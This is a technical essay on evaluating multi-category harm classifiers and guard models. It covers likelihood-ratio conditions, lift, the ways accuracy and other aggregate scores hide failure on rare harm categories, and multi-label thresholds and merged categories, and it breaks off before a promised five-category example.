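Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, thought the criticism was overstated. They agreed about cases like Webb and Ting's golfer, who plays only when the weather is pleasant and he has no other commitments. There the features determine the class, so a change in how often the golfer plays normally comes from a change in the features. But in an epidemic, the class produces the features. More people are infected, but barring a mutation, each has the same symptoms as before, so a test's rates should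 stay the same. Fawcett and Flach conceded the point about subclasses, giving the example of mobile-phone fraud, where different sorts of fraudster behave differently and one sort may grow faster than the rest.

Harm categories resemble the fraud case. If a wave of defamation doubles the size of Qwen3Guard's broad "unethical acts" category, that category's row in the confusion matrix will move towards the way the classifier labels defamation. A narrow category's row should change less. So a classifier that meets the likelihood-ratio conditions will still meet them if only the proportions of its categories change, but a change in what a category contains requires a new confusion matrix.

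### How many possible classifiers fail

Foulle also calculated that half of the space of possible normalized matrices fails the conditions when there are two categories, and exactly 90% fails when there are three.

A three-category matrix has six free numbers, two in each row, so the set of all such matrices is a six-dimensional solid. Foulle sorts the matrices by which row holds the largest entry of each column. No single row can hold all three, since each of the other rows would then add up to less than 1. One row can hold two of the three in nine ways, and integration shows that each takes up 2/45 of the solid, for a total of 40%. In the remaining 60%, the three largest entries are in different rows. They can be arranged in six ways, all equally large by symmetry. A classifier passes only if all three are on the diagonal, and that arrangement takes up 10% of the solid. Rearranging the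 labels would fix the classifiers in another 50%, but not those in the remaining 40%.

The 90% is the chance that a matrix drawn at random, with every possible row equally likely, fails. It doesn't estimate the share of real harm classifiers that fail, because training pushes the diagonal entries up. By the shortcut above, a classifier that correctly labels more than half of every category always passes. Such matrices make up only 1/64 of the solid, or 1.6%, but all decent commercial classifiers could be among them. The failure percentage also rises with the number of categories, regardless of classifier quality. Rearranging the columns of a passing matrix with m categories gives m! versions, of which only one can pass (ties aside), so the passing share is at most 1/m!. For nine categories, that is less than 1 in 360,000.

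Foulle's figure corrects an earlier one. *Volume under the ROC Surface for Multi-class Problems* (Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Salido, 2003) looked for the three-category classifiers that an evaluator can discard without knowing the costs of different errors. Under its rule, an evaluator may discard a classifier if some guesser who assigns the three labels at fixed rates does at least as well on all six kinds of error. To apply the rule, the evaluator takes, for each label, the smaller of the two rates at which the wrong categories receive it, and discards the classifier if the three numbers add up to 1 or more. A simulation with a million random points put the volume of discardable classifiers at about 1/180, which is 4.4% of the 1/8 occupied by all three-category classifiers. Foulle's figure is about twenty times as large.

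Foulle calls the 2003 rule incorrect because it rejects too few bad classifiers, and gives a balanced counterexample with rows (0, 2, 1), (0, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1). This classifier gets 2 of 9 items right, fewer than the 3 expected from guessing, and its lifts are 0, 0.75 and 0.75. The smaller of the two error rates for each label is 0, 1/3 and 1/3 respectively. These add up to only 2/3, so the rule does not reject this classifier.

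The 2003 rule clearly fails as a test of whether each label is evidence for its category. But Ferri and colleagues were asking about unknown misclassification costs, and for that purpose the rule correctly keeps the counterexample. Suppose only three errors have a cost: labelling the second category as the first, the third as the second, and the first as the third. The classifier makes these errors at rates of 0, 1/3 and 1/3, which add up to 2/3. A guesser makes them at the rates at which it uses the three labels, which always add up to 1. The classifier therefore has a lower total cost than any guesser, even though it is below chance on every category.

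## Can class imbalance hide failure on a rare category?

Class imbalance can completely hide failure on a rare category, but only under some measures. Accuracy can exceed 99% even when a classifier gets every threat wrong, and lift can stay far above 1 even when a classifier cannot tell one rare harm from another. The likelihood ratios do not depend on how common each category is, so imbalance cannot hide a failure when they are used, though it may leave too few rare examples to measure the failure reliably. A classifier with some failures can still meet Foulle's definition of "better than chance", but for a reason unrelated to imbalance.

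### Accuracy

Accuracy counts every item equally, so when most text is safe, it mostly measures performance on safe text. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 answers from seven open-weight language models. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. Live traffic has fewer malicious prompts, so its share of harmful answers may well be even lower.

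In one test set, 3.56% of the answers are harmful, so a classifier that labels every answer safe would be 96.4% accurate. On the same set, WildGuard, an open guard model, caught 73.5% of the harmful answers, and 50.1% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Those two figures also imply an accuracy of about 96.4%, so accuracy doesn't distinguish WildGuard from a classifier that catches no harmful answers.

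The tie occurs because about half of the flags (50.1%) were correct. Compared with always answering "safe", each correct flag adds one correct answer and each false alarm removes one, so a two-category guard has higher accuracy only if more than half of its flags are correct. For Llama Guard 3 8B, only 17.4% of flags were correct. Its accuracy works out to about 90.5%, well below that of "always safe", although its lift on harmful answers was 4.9. Mishra and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 for the harmful category instead of accuracy for this reason.

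High enough accuracy rules out failure, but the accuracy needed rises as the rarest category gets rarer. Suppose a classifier fails a likelihood-ratio condition by assigning label j to a larger share of category i than of category j. If r is the recall of category j, the classifier misclassifies more than a share r of category i and a share 1 − r of category j. Together, these errors must outnumber the items in the smaller of the two categories. So a classifier that makes no more errors than there are items in the rarest category meets every likelihood-ratio condition.

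In the invented example, the rarest category has 500 items, so the guarantee holds only with at most 500 errors in 100,000, or at least 99.5% accuracy. With 501 errors, it can fail. A classifier that labels all 500 threats "safe", labels one safe output "threats" and gets everything else right is 99.499% accurate but has zero recall on threats.

### Scores that adjust for category size or chance

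Researchers have several alternatives to accuracy. All of them condense the confusion matrix into one number:

- Balanced accuracy, also called macro recall, is the average of the recalls. For the invented classifier it is (0.97 + 0.50 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.56.
- Foulle's multi-category version of Youden's J is (m × balanced accuracy − 1) / (m − 1). This rescales balanced accuracy so that an uninformative classifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.
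- Cohen's kappa is still (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is now the sum over all categories of prevalence × prediction rate.
- The multi-category Matthews coefficient has the same numerator as kappa. Its denominator is the square root of (1 − the sum of the squared prevalences) × (1 − the sum of the squared prediction rates).
- Macro-F1 is the average of the categories' F1 scores.
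- Micro-F1 pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all categories before calculating a single F1.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves that micro-F1 equals accuracy. Every error is a false positive for one category and a false negative for another, so pooled precision and pooled recall both equal accuracy. This holds only if "safe" is one of the pooled categories. Without it, the invented classifier's micro-F1 drops from 0.96 to 0.26.

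"Macro-F1" is ambiguous too. Some papers use the name for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, which comes to 0.49 in the example instead of 0.47. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz read 42 overview papers from recent language-processing competitions and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric.

The table below compares the invented classifier with three others. The first is the version from the previous section that swaps the labels "harassment" and "threats", and it meets all six likelihood-ratio conditions. The second labels only 8 of the 500 threats correctly and the other 492 "safe", but otherwise matches the invented classifier. The third labels everything "safe".

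| Score | Original | Harm labels swapped | Nearly blind to threats | Always "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (micro-F1) | 95.9% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 98.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| J | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.33 | undefined |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood-ratio conditions failed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 (all ties) |

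The classifier assigns each harm label more often to the other harm than to its own, but nothing in the first column shows this. Swapping the labels corrects the problem but leaves 100 fewer correct labels, so accuracy, kappa and the Matthews coefficient all fall. An evaluator who used any of these three scores to choose between the two versions would keep the failing one.

The nearly blind classifier catches 8 threats, compared with 400 for the original, but its accuracy is less than 0.1 percentage points lower. Macro-F1 gives each category equal weight, yet it falls only from 0.47 to 0.45. The F1 for threats drops from 0.10 to 0.01, but the F1 for harassment rises from 0.33 to 0.36 because the classifier no longer labels any threats "harassment".

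Balanced accuracy moves in the right direction in both comparisons, and it does not depend on prevalence. Opitz, drawing on earlier work, interprets it in terms of betting. A gambler stakes one coin on each of the classifier's labels at fair odds, so a correct bet on a category with a prevalence of 0.5% pays 200 coins. The gambler makes a profit exactly when balanced accuracy is above 1/m. On the invented classifier, the average return is 1.67 coins per coin staked, with 0.97 coming from safe text, 0.50 from harassment and 0.20 from threats. The gambler profits overall even though the return from threats is lower than a guesser with three equally likely labels would earn on that category.

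Balanced accuracy also depends only on the diagonal of the normalized matrix, so it doesn't reflect which wrong labels the classifier assigns. Suppose the invented classifier instead assigned "safe" to every harmful output that it currently gives the wrong harm label. The recalls would not change, and balanced accuracy would still be 0.56. All six likelihood-ratio conditions would then hold, but a filter built on the classifier would let through half of the harassment and 80% of the threats.

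As with accuracy, a high enough balanced accuracy guarantees that every likelihood-ratio condition holds. Balanced accuracy is what accuracy would be if all m categories were equally common. The rarest category would then make up 1/m of the items, so a balanced accuracy of at least 1 − 1/m is sufficient. This threshold is about 0.67 for three categories and 0.89 for nine. Below it, an evaluator has to check the matrix.

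Collot and colleagues, who recommend balanced accuracy for choosing judges, give the same advice in their discussion of its limits. Their evidence for preferring it comes from two-category judges. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge chosen by balanced accuracy was the best at ranking five models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. When violations made up only 0.5% to 5% of the labelled set, the disadvantage of choosing by accuracy was more than double that on a roughly balanced set. These results support using balanced accuracy when the goal is to estimate how common violations are, but the simulations did not test whether a judge can name the type of violation.

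They also state that the average of the one-versus-rest J values remains a linear function of balanced accuracy when there are more than two categories. This is true if the categories are equally common, but not in general. For example, the invented classifier and the variant that mislabels harm only as "safe" have the same balanced accuracy, but their average one-versus-rest J values on the example traffic are 0.48 and 0.36.

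Weighting that average by prevalence hides failure on rare categories even more. Powers proposed a multi-category J weighted this way. In the example it is 0.76, and safe text contributes 0.75 of that. Foulle prefers the version in the table because, for a classifier that meets the likelihood-ratio conditions, it is close to zero only if every category's recall is close to its prediction rate.

Opitz suggests using the geometric mean of the recalls when every category matters, since one very low recall pulls it down sharply. In a 2017 competition to sort tweets by sentiment, one of two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%, while the fifth-placed system had 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%. The winner has the higher ordinary average, but the fifth-placed system has a slightly higher geometric mean. The geometric mean falls from 0.46 for the invented classifier to 0.20 for the nearly blind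 one, a much larger drop than in any other score, but it is still calculated from the diagonal alone.

Researchers disagree about whether kappa's correction for chance belongs in classifier evaluation. Labatut and Cherifi (2011), in *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison*, point out that statisticians devised it for two raters who are both trying to find an unknown truth, whereas a test set's true categories are already known. For picking the best of several classifiers on one fixed dataset, they recommend plain accuracy together with the rates for each class. Collot and colleagues reject kappa for similar reasons, and also because it shrinks when one category is rare. For instance, a two-category guard that catches 95% of harmful text and flags 3% of safe text has a kappa of 0.92 if half the text is harmful, but 0.23 if only 0.5% is harmful.

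The objection is sound when the aim is to rank classifiers. But testing whether a classifier beats guessing requires an estimate of how well guessing would do, which accuracy alone does not provide. Kappa accounts for guessing only across the classifier as a whole, so it is not enough to show that the classifier beats guessing on the threats category.

Measures of association can be even more misleading, because they do not measure whether the predicted category is the correct one. Labatut and Cherifi describe a three-category classifier that gets every item wrong by always labelling the first category as the second, the second as the third and the third as the first. Measures based on the chi-square statistic give it the highest possible score. Labatut and Cherifi list the Matthews coefficient among the association measures, but the multi-category version defined above gives this classifier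 about −0.5.

### Balancing the test set

Overall scores can hide failure on one category even when the test set has equal numbers of each. In Foulle's balanced nine-item example, the classifier gets 5 of 9 items right but none in the first category. Its kappa and J are both 0.33 and its Matthews coefficient is 0.36, all well above zero.

The same difficulty arises in boosting, a way of combining many weak classifiers into a strong one. *Multiclass Boosting* (2023) explains why, with k categories, it isn't enough to require each weak classifier to have an accuracy slightly above 1/k. Classifiers can meet that requirement without ever distinguishing between two of the categories, and then no way of combining their answers can avoid misclassifying one of the two.

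Bleakley and Ramdas (2026), in *Extreme classification*, study how to classify an item after seeing only one labelled example from each category. For K equally common categories, they consider a rule that picks two categories at random and then decides between them. The true category is one of the two with probability 2/K, so deciding by coin toss would give an accuracy of 1/K. The rule therefore exceeds 1/K if it beats a coin toss on just one pair of categories and does no worse than a coin toss on the others.

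Suppose such a rule separates safe text from harassment perfectly whenever it picks that pair, and tosses a coin in every other case. Its normalized confusion matrix is:

| True category | Labelled safe | Labelled harassment | Labelled threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Harassment | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Threats | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The classifier's accuracy on balanced data is 4/9, or 44%, compared with 33% for guessing. But it labels one third of the items in every category "threats", so that label is unrelated to an item's true category. With nine categories, perfectly distinguishing one pair of categories would raise accuracy from 11.1% to 11.4%. An evaluator with a large enough test set could still report that as better than chance.

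This cannot happen with two categories, where beating 50% on balanced data means beating chance on both. In one of Bleakley and Ramdas's examples, a nearest-neighbour rule is right 50.8% of the time overall but only 44.6% of the time on the first of two categories. It still beats chance on the first category because it applies that label to only 42.9% of the second, so the first category's lift is slightly above 1.

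They also prove that no fixed rule in their setting can exceed 50% accuracy for every pair of distributions and every unequal mix of the two categories. Accuracy is an average of the recalls weighted by prevalence, so an unknown mix can put nearly all the weight on the lowest recall. The invented classifier's accuracy could be anywhere from 20%, if all outputs were threats, to 97%, if all were safe. Accuracy on a balanced set is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in traffic.

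### How the mix of categories changes lift

Lift is calculated separately for each category, so a good result on safe text cannot directly make up for a bad one on threats. But it does depend on the mix. Foulle's identity connecting lift to the likelihood ratios can be rearranged to show how much each category counts:

1 / lift of j = sum over all i of (prevalence of i) / LR(i,j)

Here LR(j,j) is 1. For threats, safe text contributes 0.98 / 20 = 0.049, harassment contributes 0.0225 and threats contribute 0.005. The total is 0.0765, so the lift is 1 / 0.0765, or about 13.1.

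As safe text approaches 100% of traffic, the other terms vanish, and each harm's lift tends to its likelihood ratio against safe text alone. For the invented classifier these limits are 25 for harassment and 20 for threats. Any confusion between the harms drops out of the calculation. The same normalized matrix gives very different lifts for different mixes:

| Mix | Lift of harassment | Lift of threats |
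|---|---|---|
| 99.9% safe, harms 3 to 1 | 24.4 | 19.5 |
| 98% safe, harms 3 to 1 (the example) | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| Equal thirds | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Harmful outputs only, 3 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The failure appears only in the last row. Balancing the test set brings both lifts close to 1, but neither falls below 1, so the lift conditions still hold.

Safe text can hide this confusion even without extreme imbalance. If we add safe outputs one at a time to the 1,500 harassing outputs and 500 threats, the lift of harassment reaches 1 after 105 safe outputs and the lift of threats reaches 1 after 790, when safe text makes up only 28% of the test set. From then on the classifier meets the lift conditions, and adding more safe text only makes the lifts look more impressive.

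A more extreme case is a classifier that detects harm well and then picks the category at random. Suppose it labels 20% of the text in each harm category "safe", 50% "harassment" and 30% "threats", and treats safe text as the invented classifier does. Its rows for harassment and threats are identical, so it cannot tell the two apart. Yet in the example traffic, its lifts are 16.9 for harassment and 19.0 for threats. Those lifts show only that the classifier recognizes harm, so an operator would be wrong to read them as evidence that it recognizes threats.

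Imbalance can also hide a failure to detect harm. The classifier that is nearly blind to threats flags 8 of 500, or 1.6%, while it flags 3% of safe text. A filter that blocked 3% of outputs at random would stop about 15 threats, nearly twice as many. Yet the classifier meets all three lift conditions in the example traffic:

- The lift of "safe" is 1.01. The label goes to 98.4% of threats and 97% of safe text, but threats are too rare to bring the lift below 1, and harassment, which is three times as common, pulls it up.
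- The lift of "harassment" is 18.5, because no threats receive that label.
- The lift of "threats" is 1.11, because the label goes to 1.6% of threats and only 1% of safe text.

The likelihood ratio for "safe" against threats is 0.97 / 0.984 = 0.99, which is below 1 whatever the mix.

Imbalance makes one kind of failure easier to find. If the classifier gives a harm label to safe text at a higher rate than to text in the label's own category, and safe text makes up nearly all of the traffic, the safe term dominates the sum and the lift is likely to fall below 1. Lift in natural traffic is therefore a reasonable check on false alarms, though a poor one on misnaming.

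Removing the safe rows before calculating lift works when there are only two harms, as in the example. The lift of threats is then at least 1 exactly when the classifier applies the label "threats" to at least as large a share of threats as of harassment. With eight harms, a common one can hide confusion between rare ones, as safe text did before. If "unethical acts" made up most of the harmful outputs, the lift of each other harm would mostly compare it with that category, and could miss confusion between two rare harms. Comparing the entries in each column of the normalized matrix avoids this and takes no more data.

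### Labels that the classifier never uses

The likelihood-ratio conditions allow ties, and Foulle's definition of "better than chance" requires only one strict inequality in the whole table. One strict inequality is enough to distinguish the classifier from an uninformative one, which is the definition's purpose, but it doesn't establish that the classifier beats chance on each category.

One gap concerns labels that never appear. In this example there are two harms, A and B, and the classifier never applies the label "B":

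| True category | Labelled safe | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Harm A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Harm B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

The diagonal entry is the largest in the first two columns. In the third column every entry is zero, so the diagonal entry ties for the largest and the condition holds. The classifier therefore counts as better than chance, even though it labels 90% of harm B "safe" and the other 10% harm A. A classifier could behave this way if its training data contained too few examples of B, so the condition can miss failures on the categories that an evaluator should worry about.

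The classifier would instead fail if it gave the label "B" to a single safe output, because the only positive entry in the third column would then be off the diagonal. Foulle points out that a classifier fails whenever it uses a label without ever being right, and concludes that good performance on other categories cannot make up for poor performance on one. That conclusion needs an exception for labels the classifier never uses.

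In Foulle's nine-item example, the classifier wrongly gives the first label to one item. Correcting that single label would have raised its accuracy to 6/9 and made it count as better than chance. But it would still have labelled every item in the first category as the second, and it would never have used the first label. Foulle cites a classifier with this matrix, from a textbook on boosting, as an example of a weak classifier that boosting cannot use.

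### Categories exactly at chance

A classifier can also use a label regularly even though the label gives no information about which category an item belongs to. This happens in Foulle's twelve-item example with a determinant of zero, whose rows are (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The classifier still counts as better than chance, with a J of 0.125, because the first label goes to half of the first category and only a quarter of each of the others.

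However, the third column is constant. A quarter of the items in every category receive the third label, so the third category's lift is 1 whatever the mix of categories. The random-pair rule described earlier has the same fault in its "threats" column.

If the third category were a harm, the classifier would be useless for monitoring it, in spite of having passed.

### Repairing the definition

The evaluator can close both gaps by requiring, in addition to the likelihood-ratio conditions, that every column have at least one entry strictly smaller than its diagonal entry. This ensures that the classifier uses every label at least once, because a diagonal entry larger than another entry cannot be zero. Checking for unused labels separately is still useful, because an unused label may just mean that the classifier's taxonomy lacks the category, whereas a constant nonzero column means that the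 classifier applies the label without regard to the content.

This is the right repair because the repaired definition holds exactly when every category's lift is above 1 in every mix that contains all the categories. The proof uses the identity from the previous section, which writes recall minus prediction rate as a sum over the categories. The likelihood-ratio conditions already rule out negative terms. If one entry in column j is strictly smaller than the diagonal entry, that entry's term is positive as long as its category occurs in the traffic. The recall of j is then above its prediction rate, so its lift is above 1. Conversely, a constant column makes every term zero, and a failed likelihood-ratio condition makes the sum negative for some mixes.

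The repaired definition rejects Foulle's twelve-item example, the random-pair rule and the classifier that never uses "B", but it does not reject the classifier that picks the name of a harm at random. In that classifier's normalized matrix, the "harassment" column is 0.02 for safe text and 0.50 for each harm, and the "threats" column is 0.01 for safe text and 0.30 for each harm. Each diagonal entry is therefore strictly larger than the entry for safe text and equal to the entry for the other harm. The classifier beats chance on threats in every mix that includes safe text, because it only needs to recognize harm to do so.

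To rule out hidden failure on a rare category, an evaluator has to require all m(m−1) likelihood ratios to be above 1. This is the same as requiring each category's lift to be above 1 in every mix of two or more categories that includes it, such as threats and harassment alone. Such a strict rule is useful to an operator who sends threats to a human reviewer, but not to one who only needs a filter.

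Foulle suggests adding a margin by requiring every likelihood ratio to be at least 1 + δ, for some chosen δ above zero. This excludes the classifiers that boosting cannot use, since two categories that a classifier never distinguishes produce a ratio of 1. It also guarantees a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + δ) / (m + δ) for m categories. The guarantee is weak when there are many categories. If every ratio is at least 2, balanced accuracy is at least 0.50 with three categories but only 0.20 with nine.

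A classifier can satisfy every strict inequality and still miss most of a rare harm. If the classifier that never uses "B" began to apply that label to 1% of harm B, and labelled 9% of it as harm A instead of 10%, all six ratios would exceed 1, but it would still label 90% of harm B "safe". The smallest ratio, for "safe" against harm B, would be 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06, so a margin δ larger than 0.06 would catch this classifier. Requiring that ratio to be at least 2 would limit the share of harm B labelled "safe" to 47.5%.

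## What changes when the classifier can give several labels or when categories are merged?

So far each item has had one true category and one predicted category, but many harm classifiers score every category separately and apply each label whose score reaches a threshold. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard model that scores 14 harm categories this way. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that returns a separate score and flag for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag. The model in *Opir* (2026) also predicts a set of labels, because a single text can express several kinds of toxicity.

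### Several predicted labels for one true category

An evaluator can still build the table by counting each item in the column of every label it receives, or in the "safe" column if it receives none. Suppose the invented classifier is really a multi-label model, and the earlier table recorded only the highest-scoring label for each output. Its full rates could be:

| True category | No harm label ("safe") | Labelled harassment | Labelled threats | Row sum |
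|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Harassment | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| Threats | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.55 |

A quarter of harassing outputs and 55% of threats receive both harm labels, so those rows add up to more than 1.

Recall minus prediction rate can still be written as a sum over the true categories when the classifier gives several labels, because the identity requires only the prevalences, not the rows, to add up to 1. The prevalences do so whenever each item has exactly one true category. For example, the prediction rate of "threats" is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.015 × 0.30 + 0.005 × 0.65 = 0.0176, whatever other labels those outputs carry. The likelihood-ratio conditions therefore still hold if and only if every lift is at least 1 in every mix, and the evaluator can check them column by column as before.

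This version meets all six conditions. The single-label version failed two of them because "harassment" had the higher score on most of the threats that received both labels. *MLMC* (2025), which describes a tool for comparing multi-label classifiers, mentions keeping only each item's most significant label. Doing this here would test a different classifier from the one the operator runs, and would change the result from pass to fail.

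Double labels may be rarer in practice. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues' small classifiers that score each category separately give two or three categories in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts. The benchmark assigns each prompt only one category, so a second harm label always counts as an error, even if the prompt contains both harms. This makes some likelihood ratios look worse than they are.

When "safe" is itself one of the scored labels, the "safe" column should record the classifier's final verdict, since that determines what the operator blocks. GLiGuard, for example, has a "benign" label that can be assigned alongside a harm label, and a separate safe-or-unsafe decision. In the version that Zaratiana and colleagues tested, a prompt counts as unsafe if either that decision or any harm label indicates harm. A prompt can therefore be judged unsafe without receiving any harm label. Such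 a prompt belongs in no column, so a row can also add up to less than 1.

Some earlier results did depend on the row sums. With single labels, an uninformative classifier has an average recall of 1/m. A multi-label classifier that gives every item every label, including "safe", has an average recall of 1, but it is still uninformative because its prediction rates are also 1, which makes every lift 1. If "safe" instead means that the classifier applied no harm label, a classifier that applies every harm label to every item has recalls of 0, 1 and 1 in the three-category example. Its average recall is 0.67, twice the single-label chance level of 1/3.

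A low average recall can mislead too. If each of three labels is given to 10% of the items in its own category and 1% of the items in each of the others, the average recall is 0.10, but every likelihood ratio is 10.

The correct floor on average recall for a classifier that meets the conditions is the largest row sum divided by m. Each diagonal entry is at least as large as every other entry in its column, so the recalls add up to at least the sum of any row. In the example, the floor is 1.55 / 3 = 0.52 and the actual average is 0.79.

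The shortcut for pairs of categories also fails when the classifier can give several labels. With single labels, two recalls that add up to at least 1 guarantee both conditions between the two categories. A multi-label classifier could have a recall of 0.80 on harassment and 0.60 on threats and still give the "threats" label to 70% of harassing outputs but to only 60% of threatening ones. The shortcut still works between safe text and any harm, as long as "safe" means that the classifier gave no harm label.

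### Thresholds

A multi-label classifier has a confusion matrix for every setting of its thresholds. Lowering the threshold for "threats" can only raise the entries in that column. It does not change the other harm columns, but fewer items stay unlabelled, so the "safe" column needs rechecking.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) plot is the usual way to show this trade-off. For threats against harassment, each threshold gives a point. Its height is p(threats, threats), the share of threats that receive the threats label, and its horizontal position is p(harassment, threats), the share of harassing outputs that receive it. The likelihood ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point, so it is at least 1 exactly when the point lies on or above the diagonal. A label has one curve of these points for each other category, and the points for the chosen threshold must lie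 on or above the diagonal on all of the curves.

In this example, the rates at a threshold of 0.5 are those of the original single-label table:

| Threshold for "threats" | Safe text labelled | Harassment labelled | Threats labelled | Likelihood ratio against harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.22 |
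| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.21 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 fixes the failure but raises false alarms on 98,000 safe outputs from 980 to 2,940. Raising the threshold to 0.9, perhaps to make the label more trustworthy, makes it weaker evidence that an output is a threat rather than harassment, because the highest scores in this example go to harassment that sounds violent.

The area under the curve, a common summary, would not show this. It is the probability that a random threat scores higher than a random harassing output, with ties counted as half. Joining the points above with straight lines gives an area of 0.54, slightly better than the 0.50 of guessing, although the classifier fails at two of the four thresholds. An evaluator has to test the threshold the operator will use.

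Tuning thresholds also requires harmless text. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues built a way to tune each category's threshold separately, but they kept every threshold at 0.5 because their development set contained no harmless prompts. Tuning on that set would have lowered the thresholds to catch more harm without measuring the extra false alarms.

GLiGuard's thresholds are not fully independent, because the model applies the highest-scoring label when none reaches 0.5. Raising every threshold above the highest possible score would therefore give each item exactly one label instead of none.

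The matrix can also change while the threshold stays the same. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide warns developers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on category scores, because the company plans to keep upgrading the model that produces the scores.

### Overlapping true categories

A bigger problem arises when an item can truly belong to several categories. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers checked question-and-answer pairs against 14 kinds of harm, and a pair could belong to more than one. Discrimination and hate speech had a correlation of 0.408. In OpenAI's scheme, some categories overlap by definition, because "harassment/threatening" covers harassment that also includes violence or serious harm.

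The prevalences then sum to more than 1, so the identity no longer applies to the rows as they stand. *MLCM* calls the ordinary confusion matrix undefined in this situation and proposes a multi-label replacement. An evaluator can still make the column comparisons after deciding which items go in each row.

Suppose 300 of the 1,500 harassing outputs are also threats, which leaves 200 threats that are not harassment. The table lists the outputs by their exact set of true labels:

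| True labels | Items | Labelled harassment | Labelled threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (safe) | 98,300 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Harassment only | 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Harassment and threats | 300 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Threats only | 200 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Exact sets divide the items without overlap, so the theory applies again, except that every row whose set includes threats should now receive the label "threats" at least as often as any row whose set does not. The classifier fails here because it gives "threats" to 15% of outputs that are only threats but 20% of those that are only harassment.

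Treating each set of labels as its own category leaves fewer items in each one. The 500 threats split into groups of 300 and 200, and 14 harm categories allow 16,384 possible sets. The smaller BeaverTails release has about 17,300 unsafe pairs, or roughly one per set. Most sets will never occur, and many of the others will contain only a few items. An expert quoted in *MLMC* considered using a row for every combination but doubted that it would scale.

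The alternative is to compare all items in category j with the items that belong to category i but not j. The classifier assigns the label "threats" to 240 of the 500 threats (0.70 × 300 + 0.15 × 200), or 48%, and to 20% of harassing outputs that contain no threat. The likelihood ratio is 2.4, so the classifier passes comfortably. This method uses all 500 threats and needs only m(m−1) comparisons, however many sets there are.

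The pooled 48% is less meaningful because it averages two very different groups, hiding that the classifier mostly recognizes threats when they come with harassment. The pooled comparison also now depends on how common the overlap is. If fewer than one threat in 11 were also harassment, the average would fall below 20% and the same classifier would fail.

Pooled rows can also overlap, and a category can then pass every pairwise comparison with a lift below 1. Suppose the items that lack j divide equally into A only, B only and both, and the classifier gives label j to every item in the first two groups and none in the third. Half the A items and half the B items receive the label, but so do two thirds of all items that lack j. A recall of 60% for j would therefore pass both pairwise comparisons, but the lift would be below 1 because 60% is less than two thirds. An evaluator who pools rows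 should check the ordinary lift as well.

Items that lack j are the better default, with exact sets added for any overlap common enough to measure. The default also handles nested categories sensibly. All threatening harassment is also harassment, so none of it is among the items that lack harassment. The comparison that would penalize the classifier for labeling threatening harassment as "harassment" therefore has no items and drops out.

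Another option is to leave out items that carry both labels. *A Correction Method of a Binary Classifier Applied to Multi-label Pairwise Models* (2017) starts from a pairwise method that leaves them out in training, but adds them back when estimating the confusion matrix because they may improve the estimate where both labels are common. For a harm classifier, leaving them out would discard the 300 outputs that are both threatening and harassing, which are arguably the ones an operator most wants to catch.

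### Merging categories

Teams often group fine categories into broader ones, as da Cruz Filho and colleagues did with the 12 MLCommons hazards. If each item has one true category and the classifier meets the likelihood-ratio conditions, merging all the categories except one (the one-versus-rest reduction) is safe, because those conditions keep the lift at 1 or more in every mix.

For "safe", this means that if a classifier passes the test, its decisions to block or allow are at least as good as chance, whatever the mix of harms. But a classifier can beat chance as a filter and still fail the test. The original invented classifier does this, because it fails two misnaming conditions.

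Partial merges carry no such guarantee. Foulle gives a balanced example with eight items in each of four categories:

| True category | Labelled first | Labelled second | Labelled third | Labelled fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fourth | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Every diagonal entry is the largest in its column or tied for largest, so the classifier passes. Now merge the first category with the second and the third with the fourth:

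| True category | Labelled first or second | Labelled third or fourth |
|---|---|---|
| First or second | 8 | 8 |
| Third or fourth | 9 | 7 |

The merged classifier does worse than chance, because it gives the label "first or second" to 8 of the 16 items in that group and 9 of the 16 in the other. This happens because items in the fourth category get the first label as often as items in the first category do, and the second label as often as items in the second category do. Items in the first category rarely get the second label, so they get fewer of the two labels in total than items in the fourth.

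Foulle's example relies on ties, but the problem does not. In this invented five-category classifier, every likelihood ratio is above 1:

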